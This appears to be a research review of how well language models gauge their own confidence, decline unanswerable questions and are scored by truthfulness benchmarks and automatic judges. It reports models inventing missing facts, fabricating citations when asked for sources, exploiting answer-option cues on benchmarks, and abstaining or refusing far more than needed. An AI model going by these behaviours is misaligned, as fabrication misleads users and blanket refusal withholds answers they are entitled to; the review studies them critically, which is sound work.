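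To test whether the phrases caused the overconfidence, the researchers told each model to avoid its top five. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, but the results only partly support their conclusion that this calibrates models without hurting performance. Qwen3 did improve, with ECE falling from 0.198 to 0.166 and accuracy rising from 75.9% to 82.6%. But the biggest drop in ECE, from 0.245 to 0.079, was in a Llama model distilled from R1 whose accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about the same as random guessing. And when the researchers told the models to use the phrases, which should have made calibration worse, ECE fell in five of the nine. Changing the instructions affects confidence, but the phrases themselves may have little effect on it.

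Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning makes small models overconfident. In their account, a model commits to an early guess, and everything it writes afterwards makes that guess look better supported. This is plausible and fits the cases in which Zhao and colleagues saw models return repeatedly to a wrong answer. But the experiment adds little support, because it used 47 trick questions, fewer than half of the 1,368 requests produced a usable answer, and only Llama-3.1-8B was tested with different amounts of reasoning.

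The figures are also inconsistent. Hiremath and Hiremath report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every reasoning length. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than that gap, so it should have been above 0.25 at every length, but they report 0.104 for short reasoning, 0.050 for medium and 0.015 for long. If those ECE figures were correct, they would mean that longer reasoning improved calibration.

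### Why the results conflict

These studies' findings about prompts conflict less than their titles suggest. Yoon's main result comes from comparing models with different training, whereas Cheng's comes from comparing prompts. Yoon's ordinary models also showed no improvement in calibration when they reasoned without examples to imitate.

The choice of confidence measure probably explains much of the remaining conflict. Once a model has written that the answer must be B, "B" is by far the most likely next token, whatever the chance that B is right. The option's probability then mostly reflects whether the answer fits the reasoning. A stated percentage can still reflect doubts raised during the reasoning. Models distilled from R1 looked better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues asked for a percentage and worse when Cheng and colleagues measured the options' probabilities. But the choice of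 measure can't explain all of the conflict, because Cheng and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own certainty also became less informative after reasoning.

Model size may also matter, since the advantage of reasoning models grew with size in Yoon's tests and most of the discouraging results come from models with about 8 billion parameters. The type of task seems less important, since Yoon and colleagues found much the same pattern on factual and multiple-choice questions. None of these studies varies size, task and measure together, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

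### When it pays to decline

A model could also act on its confidence by declining to answer, but reasoning doesn't automatically lead it to do so. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out that step-by-step prompting includes no decision about whether to answer, and that a model can reason coherently to a false conclusion.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding that decision to the question, as a scoring rule. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

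$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where $t$ is zero. A wrong answer loses no points, so the expected score is $p$, and a guess can never do worse than declining. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being Kalai's birthday, so it has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way.

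In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) update the argument with tests on current models. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies were inconsistent. This method reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

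If the prompt includes the scoring rule for errors, the same model can guess on an exam and hold back elsewhere. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost everything, though it gets more than three-quarters wrong. When the prompt sets no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini guesses and becomes the more accurate of the two.

### Questions that have no answer

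A model should also decline when a question has no definite answer. A user might write that a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give her, without mentioning the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets of such questions. Some rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information, and others have answers that nobody knows or that may have changed since the model's training. A reply counts as abstention if it says "I don't know", asks for the missing detail or points out the problem.

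Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models had abstention rates 24% lower on average than the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The models often made up the missing information and then gave a definite answer. Letting the two models reason for longer raised their accuracy, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

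Two pairs of models are a small sample. One of the two reasoning models was also distilled, and models of that type lost factual accuracy in Yao's tests. But reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also reduced abstention in Tülu 3, an open model whose training stages the researchers could compare. Both results make sense if training rewards definite answers and every training problem has one.

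The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models answered problems they had internally registered as unsolvable.

When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question) describing when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models did so more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. They doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying problem, and they may be right, but it helped more than using a bigger model, which made almost no difference. The automatic judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

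### Do models obey a stated threshold?

A system prompt can describe a missing weight or a false premise. It's harder to describe a fact that the model doesn't know well, so researchers have tried giving the model a probability threshold. One prompt, from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), tells the model to answer only if its probability of being right exceeds the threshold, and otherwise to return "IDK". In the prompt's two worked examples, the model answers "Paris" for the capital of France and "IDK" when asked which number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday. Neither example is a question whose answer the model might or might not know, which is where a threshold would matter.

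Moon tested whether the number has any effect by asking short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Some prompts gave only Kalai's scoring rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average percentage of questions that the models declined.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
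| Without the "I abstain" line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points wherever the prompt stated a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not usefully increase abstention, and without the extra line the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold. Someone who tested only one threshold with the extra line could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models were following the rule.

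Such heavy abstention also loses correct answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 declined to answer 483 of 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly, or about 155.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct. If that probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where always following the threshold scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about three points.

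Stronger models also ignored penalties for wrong answers in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were told that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choices about whether to answer on that exam matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

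The same happens with code. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a prompt told models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and said that "I don't know" carried no penalty. One task asked for a program to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. A model called OpenCoder still answered, but its program checks for a sum of two squares.

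Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions and first measured the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other large models with no option to decline. When they added that option, the models mostly declined the questions on which they had been less confident. The researchers then altered Gemma's internal activity. Gemma declined less often when they shifted this activity towards a high-confidence pattern, and more often when they shifted it the other way. All four models also declined more often when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering.

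These results are mostly consistent if a model's confidence influences whether it declines, but the model doesn't accurately compare that confidence with the threshold in the prompt. With four options, the best guess should be right at least 25% of the time, so a threshold of 10% should never make a model decline. Yet Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at that threshold. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 also declined more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all of them scored worse than if they had declined every question.

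The instructions differed too. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then compare the rating with the threshold, which may be easier than working out what a penalty implies. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions when first given the option, so their sample favours models that decline more often.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

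Software can make the comparison instead: it prompts the model for an answer and a confidence level, then withholds the answer if the confidence is too low. When Wang and colleagues did this using the models' stated percentages, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

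All of those improved scores are still below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Stated confidence was too high for the threshold to filter out enough wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50.

The software Moon corrected for this kind of overconfidence by asking each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, then using questions with known answers to convert the reply into a realistic probability. The small models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got 71% of those right. At 0.9 they answered 4% and got 89% right. The correction didn't always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and again scored worse than if they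 had declined every question.

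## What do truthfulness scores measure?

Moon tested small models on PopQA with a score that subtracts points for each wrong answer, and the models scored below zero. The same replies would have received a positive score on ordinary accuracy, which treats wrong answers and declined questions alike. A researcher's choice between such scores can therefore determine whether an instruction seems to work.

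TruthfulQA, the best-known test, mainly measures how often a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model can do well on the written version by declining to answer, and on the multiple-choice versions partly by picking up on how the true answers are worded. Newer tests count declined questions separately, which helps a lot, but the same set of answers can still give an error rate of 5% or 10%, depending on whether the errors are divided by all questions or only by those the model answered. Automatic judges agree with people about 90% of the time, which is enough to detect a large improvement, but many improvements from prompting are small.

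### How TruthfulQA works

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions meant to make a model repeat false beliefs that appear often in its training text. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A mid-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

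TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that were written so that some people would get them wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The first 437 are what remained of a larger set after removing questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably answered correctly. The other 380 were written later in the same spirit but not tested on the model. More than half of the questions were therefore kept because one particular model did not reliably answer them correctly. A model that fails 40% of them could be wrong far less often on the questions people normally ask.

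The reference answers aren't perfect either. One outside checker looked at 100 questions and disagreed with the researchers on 7 of them. Another person, who had internet access, answered 250 questions, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. Lin, Hilton and Evans suspect that both people made some mistakes. Even so, a difference of a few points between two very high scores means little.

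In the main version of the test, the model answers each question in about a sentence, and a person or an automatic judge decides whether the answer is truthful. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. "I don't know" also counts as truthful, as does a true remark unrelated to the question.

Lin, Hilton and Evans were well aware of this, so they also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The second score changes the picture a great deal:

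| | True (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with internet access | 94 | 87 |
| Largest GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58 | 21 |

The "helpful" prompt encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful, and it produced the highest truthfulness score of any model tested. But 37 of its 58 points came from true answers that told the reader nothing useful. Across the prompts tested, the wording had a large effect on how often GPT-3 was truthful but no significant effect on how often it was both truthful and informative. So the better prompts replaced false answers with uninformative ones. A reader who saw only the truthfulness score would have misunderstood this result, which is one of the earliest on whether instructions reduce falsehoods.

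Instruction-tuned models can produce the same effect without a special prompt. In a 2024 test, Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct declined 43.94% of the TruthfulQA questions and was truthful on 65.50% of the rest. Out of every 100 questions, it declined about 44, answered 37 truthfully and answered 19 falsely. The model therefore scores 81% if declining counts as truthful, 65.5% if declined questions are excluded, and 37% if they are included but earn no credit.

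A hypothetical second model that answered all 100 questions and got 75 right would score 75% on all three measures. It would rank below Llama on the first measure and above it on the other two. Both rankings are defensible, because the second model would give twice as many true answers as Llama but also more false ones (25 compared with 19). A user who can easily look things up might prefer Llama, and one who needs an answer might prefer the second model.

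In the original multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write anything. The researchers take a list of true and false reference answers, compute the probability that the model would give each one, and score the question by the share that falls on the true answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{true}} P(a \mid \text{question})}{\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{true or false}} P(a \mid \text{question})}$$

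If a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and three false ones 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, its score is the true answers' share of the total, 0.03/0.10, or 30%. A common variant, MC1, has one true answer among several false ones, and the model gets the point if it gives the true one the highest probability.

Scoring by probability removes most of the benefit of declining, because the model has to spread its probability over the listed answers. But a model that puts most of its probability on a misconception might still decline or add a warning when it writes freely. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that preference training barely changed their Llama model's multiple-choice score, but this doesn't rule out a change in what the model would have written.

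### Scoring well without reading the question

Many researchers now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, which invites ordinary exam tricks. Turner and Kurzeja demonstrated this in January 2025, as Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues recount in *Judging by the Cover* (2026). One of the questions is whether water can be turned into wine, and it has four options:

- No, it cannot.
- Yes, miracles allow it.
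- Yes, Jesus did it.
- Yes, it can.

A test-taker can rule out wrong options without knowing any chemistry or even seeing the question. Only one option can be correct. If Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, and the last option would be correct too. The same is true of the option about miracles, so both must be wrong. A test-taker can also notice that three options mean yes and one means no, and choose the odd one out.

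Turner and Kurzeja labelled 256 questions by hand and calculated that a simple decision tree combining the two tricks would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. This theoretical figure may be slightly too high because of a labelling error they later found. A language model that applied the tricks without seeing the questions got about two-thirds right, still more than the 60% GPT-4 scored on its release.

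None of this proves that models were using the tricks. The TruthfulQA researchers responded with a new version that pairs each question with one true answer and one false one, so that there is no odd one out. Models' scores on the old and new versions were closely related, so the researchers concluded that past results were probably valid. They also argued that a model relying on the extra options for clues should have done worse with only two, whereas nearly all models did better. This second argument is weak because guessing is right half the time with two options and less than a quarter of the time with five, so scores should rise anyway.

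The new version turned out to have a weakness of its own. Namjoo and colleagues took its 790 pairs (27 of the original questions have no suitable false answer) and measured six features of each answer:

- whether it starts with a negation such as "no"
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the vocabulary is

They gave these six numbers to a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and tested it on pairs not used in training. It classified answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. It had no access to the questions, and the six numbers contain no information about an answer's subject. Most of the information came from the count of negations. Without that count, accuracy fell to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point.

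Namjoo and colleagues caution that "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. A true answer to whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, will naturally contain a negation. This pattern of negation comes from the subject of the test as much as from careless writing, and a person who had learned to distrust popular beliefs would show it too.

But it does limit what we can conclude about an instruction from a higher score. Suppose a prompt tells a model to question every premise, and the model starts to say "no" more often. Its TruthfulQA score would probably rise, whether or not it had become better at telling true claims from false ones. On questions where the surprising answer is yes, the same habit would lead to more wrong answers. Prompts can have this kind of indiscriminate effect. When Zhao and Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3 to check answers in a structured way, it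 flagged more true answers as well as more false ones.

### Cleaning the test

To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the remaining pairs.
2. Give each pair a score for how far its two answers differ in the direction that the classifier relies on.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, fit the classifier again, and repeat until it can barely separate true answers from false ones.
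4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't bring the pattern back.

This left 476 pairs, or 60% of the original, with at least one in every category. The classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%.

Cleaning changed the models' rankings only modestly. The rankings of 14 open models on the cleaned and full sets had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means identical order. Random sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so most of the change could have come from having fewer questions. Most of the 14 models are small and some, such as GPT-2, are very old, so this is only limited evidence about current models.

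The pattern is more harmful when researchers use TruthfulQA for training. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognise true statements, each using the internal representations of a different language model. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the usual style reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and negative, while the true one was a short positive statement. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Eight of the nine classifiers did better with the cleaned set. On questions without the reversed style, the choice of training set made no significant difference to any of them.

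The cleaned set removes a shortcut, but 45% is still below chance, which suggests that some of the pattern survives. Namjoo and colleagues say that their six features can't establish that a set is free of clues. They also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a small model, trained on the two options without the question, reached 83% on the new version. Some of that score probably reflects real knowledge. "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" is recognisably false even without the question, so a high score in this test doesn't always mean that the model relied on clues.

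Other benchmarks have the same fault, some to a much greater degree. The question-answering part of HaluEval pairs correct answers that average 2.3 words with hallucinated ones that average 11.2, so a model could do very well on it by choosing the shorter answer. The six features have an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval and 0.715 on TruthfulQA.

This matters for one of the disagreements over reasoning models. Li and Ng found that reasoning models hallucinate more, using HaluEval as one of their three tests. If reasoning makes a model favor fuller answers, it would lose points on HaluEval even if its knowledge were unchanged. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and Ng traced most of the errors they read to faulty reasoning steps, but the HaluEval result deserves less weight than the other two.

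### Misconceptions, hallucination and general ability

Even a clean version of TruthfulQA would cover only one kind of non-factual answer. *HalluLens* (Bang et al.) argues against using it to test for hallucination at all. A model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is faithfully repeating its training data, so by the paper's definition it isn't hallucinating.

The objection matters in practice because repeating a misconception and inventing a fact probably need different remedies. An instruction that steers a model away from superstitions might not help with obscure facts it never learned.

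A second objection is that the test mostly measures how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general capability score, then compared it with their results on benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety. For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the correlation coefficient was 0.812 (reported as 81.2%). In a simple linear fit, capability would account for about two-thirds of the variation in scores between models (0.812² ≈ 0.66).

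A new model's higher TruthfulQA score isn't enough to show special progress on truthfulness, because a model that is better at everything would be expected to score higher too. The developer would have to show that the score is higher than expected for a model of its overall ability.

The correlation between truthfulness and capability doesn't show that they are the same thing. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller, because it had learned the misconceptions better. The relationship has since reversed, partly because developers began to train models on preferred answers, which discourages popular myths, and the developers with the most capable models tend to do this most thoroughly. The correlation also uses scores from the multiple-choice version,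 which has exploitable options, and a capable model may simply be better at exploiting them.

The correlation is even weaker evidence about the effect of prompts, because it compares different models, whereas a test of an instruction compares the same model with and without it. If the instruction raises the score, the cause can't be greater knowledge, because the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The rise could still come from better test-taking, more frequent refusals or a tendency to answer "no".

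The test also has fewer and fewer errors left to detect. Namjoo and colleagues report that current models come close to the human baseline on the two-choice version. The questions have been public since 2021, so many models have probably seen them in training, and the cleaned set has the same problem.

### What to divide the errors by

Suppose that a model faces 100 factual questions, gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and declines 45. Its error rate could be any of these:

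- 5%, as a share of all 100 questions
- 9.1%, as a share of the 55 it attempted
- 10%, as a share of the 50 it did not get right

The first figure is the chance that a question gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The third is how often the model makes something up when it doesn't answer correctly.

The three error rates can move in different directions. Suppose an update lets the model correctly answer 40 of the 45 questions it had declined, so that it now has 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 declined. The number of wrong answers has not changed, so they are still 5% of all questions. They have fallen from 9.1% to 5.3% of attempts, but risen from 10% to 50% of the questions the model did not get right.

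The last measure is widely used because Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, reports it as the "hallucination rate" in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) designed the benchmark to test whether a model recalls facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. For the first version, an automated system used authoritative sources to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching.

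The definitions are set out in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. If $C$ is the number of right answers, $X$ the number of wrong ones and $N$ the number of questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{X}{N-C} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C-X}{N}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate includes partial answers as well as declined questions. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It is Kalai's scoring rule with a threshold of 50%, because a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds.

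The share of all questions a model answers wrongly is $h(1-a)$, where $h$ is its published hallucination rate and $a$ is its published accuracy. This conversion substantially changes the comparison between Google's model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures, and the share of attempts excludes partial answers.

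| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong, of all questions* | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Wrong, of attempts* | 13% | 23% |
| Wrong, of those not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 15% | 51% |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |

Astra gives about two and a half times as many wrong answers as the other model, and any given answer from it is less than twice as likely to be wrong. Its hallucination rate is more than three times as high, which exaggerates the difference. The net scores are almost equal because Astra also gives 13 more right answers per 100 questions.

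Which model is more truthful depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If wrong answers carry no penalty, Astra leads by 63 to 50. If each wrong answer loses one point, the two are level. If each loses three points, the penalty for a 75% threshold, the same answers would give Argon 27.5 and Astra about 6. The three-point penalty is probably the right one for someone looking up a drug dose, and no penalty is probably right for someone brainstorming quiz questions.

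A very low hallucination rate isn't necessarily a good sign. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, at 1%. A model that small can't store much knowledge, so it presumably got its rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new one of 3,000 questions. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but individual results moved much more. Argon's hallucination rate, for example, fell from 15% on the old set to 4% on the new one. The 2-point change in the average net score doesn't explain a drop that large, so it isn't safe to compare hallucination rates across the two versions.

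On the new set at the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but the published figures imply that it also gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. They imply that Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Fable's net score is lower because it gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon but about 17 more wrong ones.

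(Carbon's 11% doesn't match the 4.2% that Voss reported for the same model. Argon's rate on this benchmark was 4%, so Voss may have mixed up the two models or used a different test.)

OpenAI's newest models also combine high accuracy with high hallucination rates. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, but gave it a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that most of Astra's answers are false. If Astra got 65% of the questions right, for example, it would have given about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, or roughly a quarter of its attempts.

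That is still a lot of confident falsehoods from one of the best models available, but scores have improved considerably since Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025. At that time, the best model had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

Artificial Analysis now does not rely on the net score in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy 10% of the weight in the ranking and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Under these weights, the old figures for Argon and Astra would put Argon slightly ahead, although Astra leads by one point on the net score. Reporting accuracy and the hallucination rate separately is better, because readers can then work out whichever rate matters to them.

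Scoring long answers also requires choosing what to count. FActScore and HalluHard count claims rather than questions. If a biography has 10 claims and 2 are false, its error rate is 20%. If the model adds 10 easy, true claims, the rate falls to 10%, but the same two false claims remain. Scores that count whole questions, such as Hallucination F1, don't have this problem.

### When software does the grading

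Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most experiments on instructions use software to decide which answers are false. Two automatic measures of the same answers can lead to different conclusions about whether an instruction helped.

Nguyen and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with the names and numbers changed, to test their method of tagging facts in the question. A consistency-based score, where lower means fewer signs of hallucination, fell from 44.60 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 36.18 with tags. But an automatic judge found hallucinations in 14.50% of answers with both methods.

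Consistency scores are based on the idea that a model will give the same answer every time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it hasn't. For example, a program could flag DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday without having the correct date.

Like self-checks from memory, these scores miss errors that the model makes every time. Misconceptions are the obvious case.

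An instruction can also make answers more alike without making them more accurate. Tagged answers to the same problem all repeat the question, so they share a lot of text. This could lower the consistency-based score even if the errors stayed the same, which would explain why the judge's results did not change, though nobody seems to have tested it. The judge's results may also have failed to reflect a real improvement. A rate of 14.50% would match 29 errors in 200 answers, and in a sample of about that size, sampling noise could easily hide a change of a few points.

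Automatic judges classify an answer as true or false, usually with a reference answer or a source as additional input. An early example is GPT-judge, a small version of GPT-3 that Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned on TruthfulQA answers. About 6,900 of its training examples were reference answers, and about 15,500 were model answers labelled by people. Its labels matched human labels 90–96% of the time on answers from models that were not represented in its training data.

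Later judges, including those used for AbstentionBench and HalluHard, have similar records. Kulkarni and colleagues compared several kinds of metric and found that many often fail to match human judgments. Using GPT-4 as a judge gave the best results overall. Simple word-overlap measures, which some older studies use, are much less trustworthy.

Whether 90% agreement between a judge and people is good depends on how many of the answers are false. If 94% of a model's answers are true, a judge that approved everything would agree with people 94% of the time and catch no errors. As models improve and false answers become rarer, overall agreement becomes a poorer guide to how well a judge finds them.

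What matters for testing an instruction is whether the judge makes the same mistakes with and without it. Let $f$ be the true share of false answers, $s$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $r$ the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is

$$\text{reported rate} = f\,s + (1-f)\,r$$

If 10% of a model's answers are false, and a judge flags 90% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones, the reported rate of false answers is 9% plus 4.5%, or 13.5%. The judge's labels match human labels 94.5% of the time. If the judge's two flagging rates stay the same, a real improvement still shows up but looks slightly smaller. Halving the false answers to 5% would lower the reported rate to 9.25%, a drop of 4.25 points instead of 5.

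Now suppose the instruction makes the model write in a more careful style, with sources and numbered steps, but doesn't change the number of false answers. If that style leads the judge to wrongly flag only 2% of true answers, the reported rate falls to 10.8%. A paper could describe this as a 20% reduction in hallucinations, even though the model gave just as many false answers as before.

Grounded and step-by-step instructions change the style of an answer almost by design, so experiments that use judges influenced by style could mistake a change in style for a change in truthfulness. Some judges also give refusals good scores, as Kulkarni and colleagues found with Gemma, so a prompt could lower the measured hallucination rate just by making the model decline more often. A single agreement figure, averaged over all kinds of answers, can't rule out either problem. People would have to check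 a sample of the answers written under each instruction and measure the judge's errors separately for each.

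## What comparison would show that the instructions caused a gain?

Even when people have checked the grading, a higher score doesn't show why a new instruction worked. The answers may be more accurate for some reason other than tying steps to facts or checking a draft. There are five common alternatives, and each has its own control:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model writes more text | Give both prompts the same token budget |
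| Worked examples in the prompt teach the task | Use the same examples without the structure |
| The researchers kept the prompt that scored best | Test it on questions that played no part in the choice |
| The model declines more often | Compare the prompts at equal coverage |
| Chance | Run a paired significance test on enough questions |

These controls matter because most gains from prompting are small. In the best available test of tagging, about a third of the gain remained when the tags in the examples' answers were misplaced. A gain of 2.5 points on 400 questions could easily be due to chance, and confirming a gain that small usually takes well over a thousand questions.

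### More text

Instructions to reason, cite or check nearly always lengthen the answer, and extra tokens can help regardless of their content. Gekhman and colleagues got most of the benefit of reasoning from a repeated filler phrase. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) found a similar effect in *Score × Decoder*, where a small model judged its own answers to mathematics problems. Inserting a countdown such as "50, 49, 48" before the verdict made the verdicts more reliable, and worked better than inserting a row of dots.

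*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) shows how to control for length exactly, though it measures persuasion instead of accuracy. Its experiment replaced a model's reasoning with either the same number of meaningless padding tokens or the model's conclusion repeated to the same length. The persuasion score was 65.8% with the real reasoning, 62.3% with padding and 70.9% with repetition.

Length could also contribute to the gain from tagging. On one set of reading questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that tagged answers averaged 469 tokens, compared with 62 for ordinary step-by-step answers, mostly because the model repeats the passage before giving a tagged answer. But repeating the question without tags produced less than a third of the method's average gain, so length is probably not the main cause.

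An equal token budget can make a comparison misleading if it is too small. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, gave Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a small open model, at most 2,048 tokens per mathematics problem. Asking for three short lines of reasoning instead of a full derivation raised its correct answers from 28 to 40 out of 60. On 13 problems, the model ran out of tokens when asked for a full derivation but finished when asked for three lines. Twelve of those 13 answers changed from wrong to right, which accounts for the whole net gain.

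In a test on 60 other problems, the prompt still asked for a full derivation, but the last 128 tokens were reserved for an answer. This raised the score from 38 to 50, compared with 41 for the prompt asking for short reasoning. The full-derivation prompt had scored lower mostly because the model ran out of tokens before it finished, so a fair comparison needs a token limit that responses to either prompt rarely reach.

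Tests of prompts that request sources also need to control for length. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine, changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabricated citations in instruction-tuned models. The increase was 47.8 points larger than the change in base models, most of which fabricated less when asked.

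A control prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations. Asking for citations led to more fabrication than this control, by 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the one planned in advance. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but answer length doesn't explain it.

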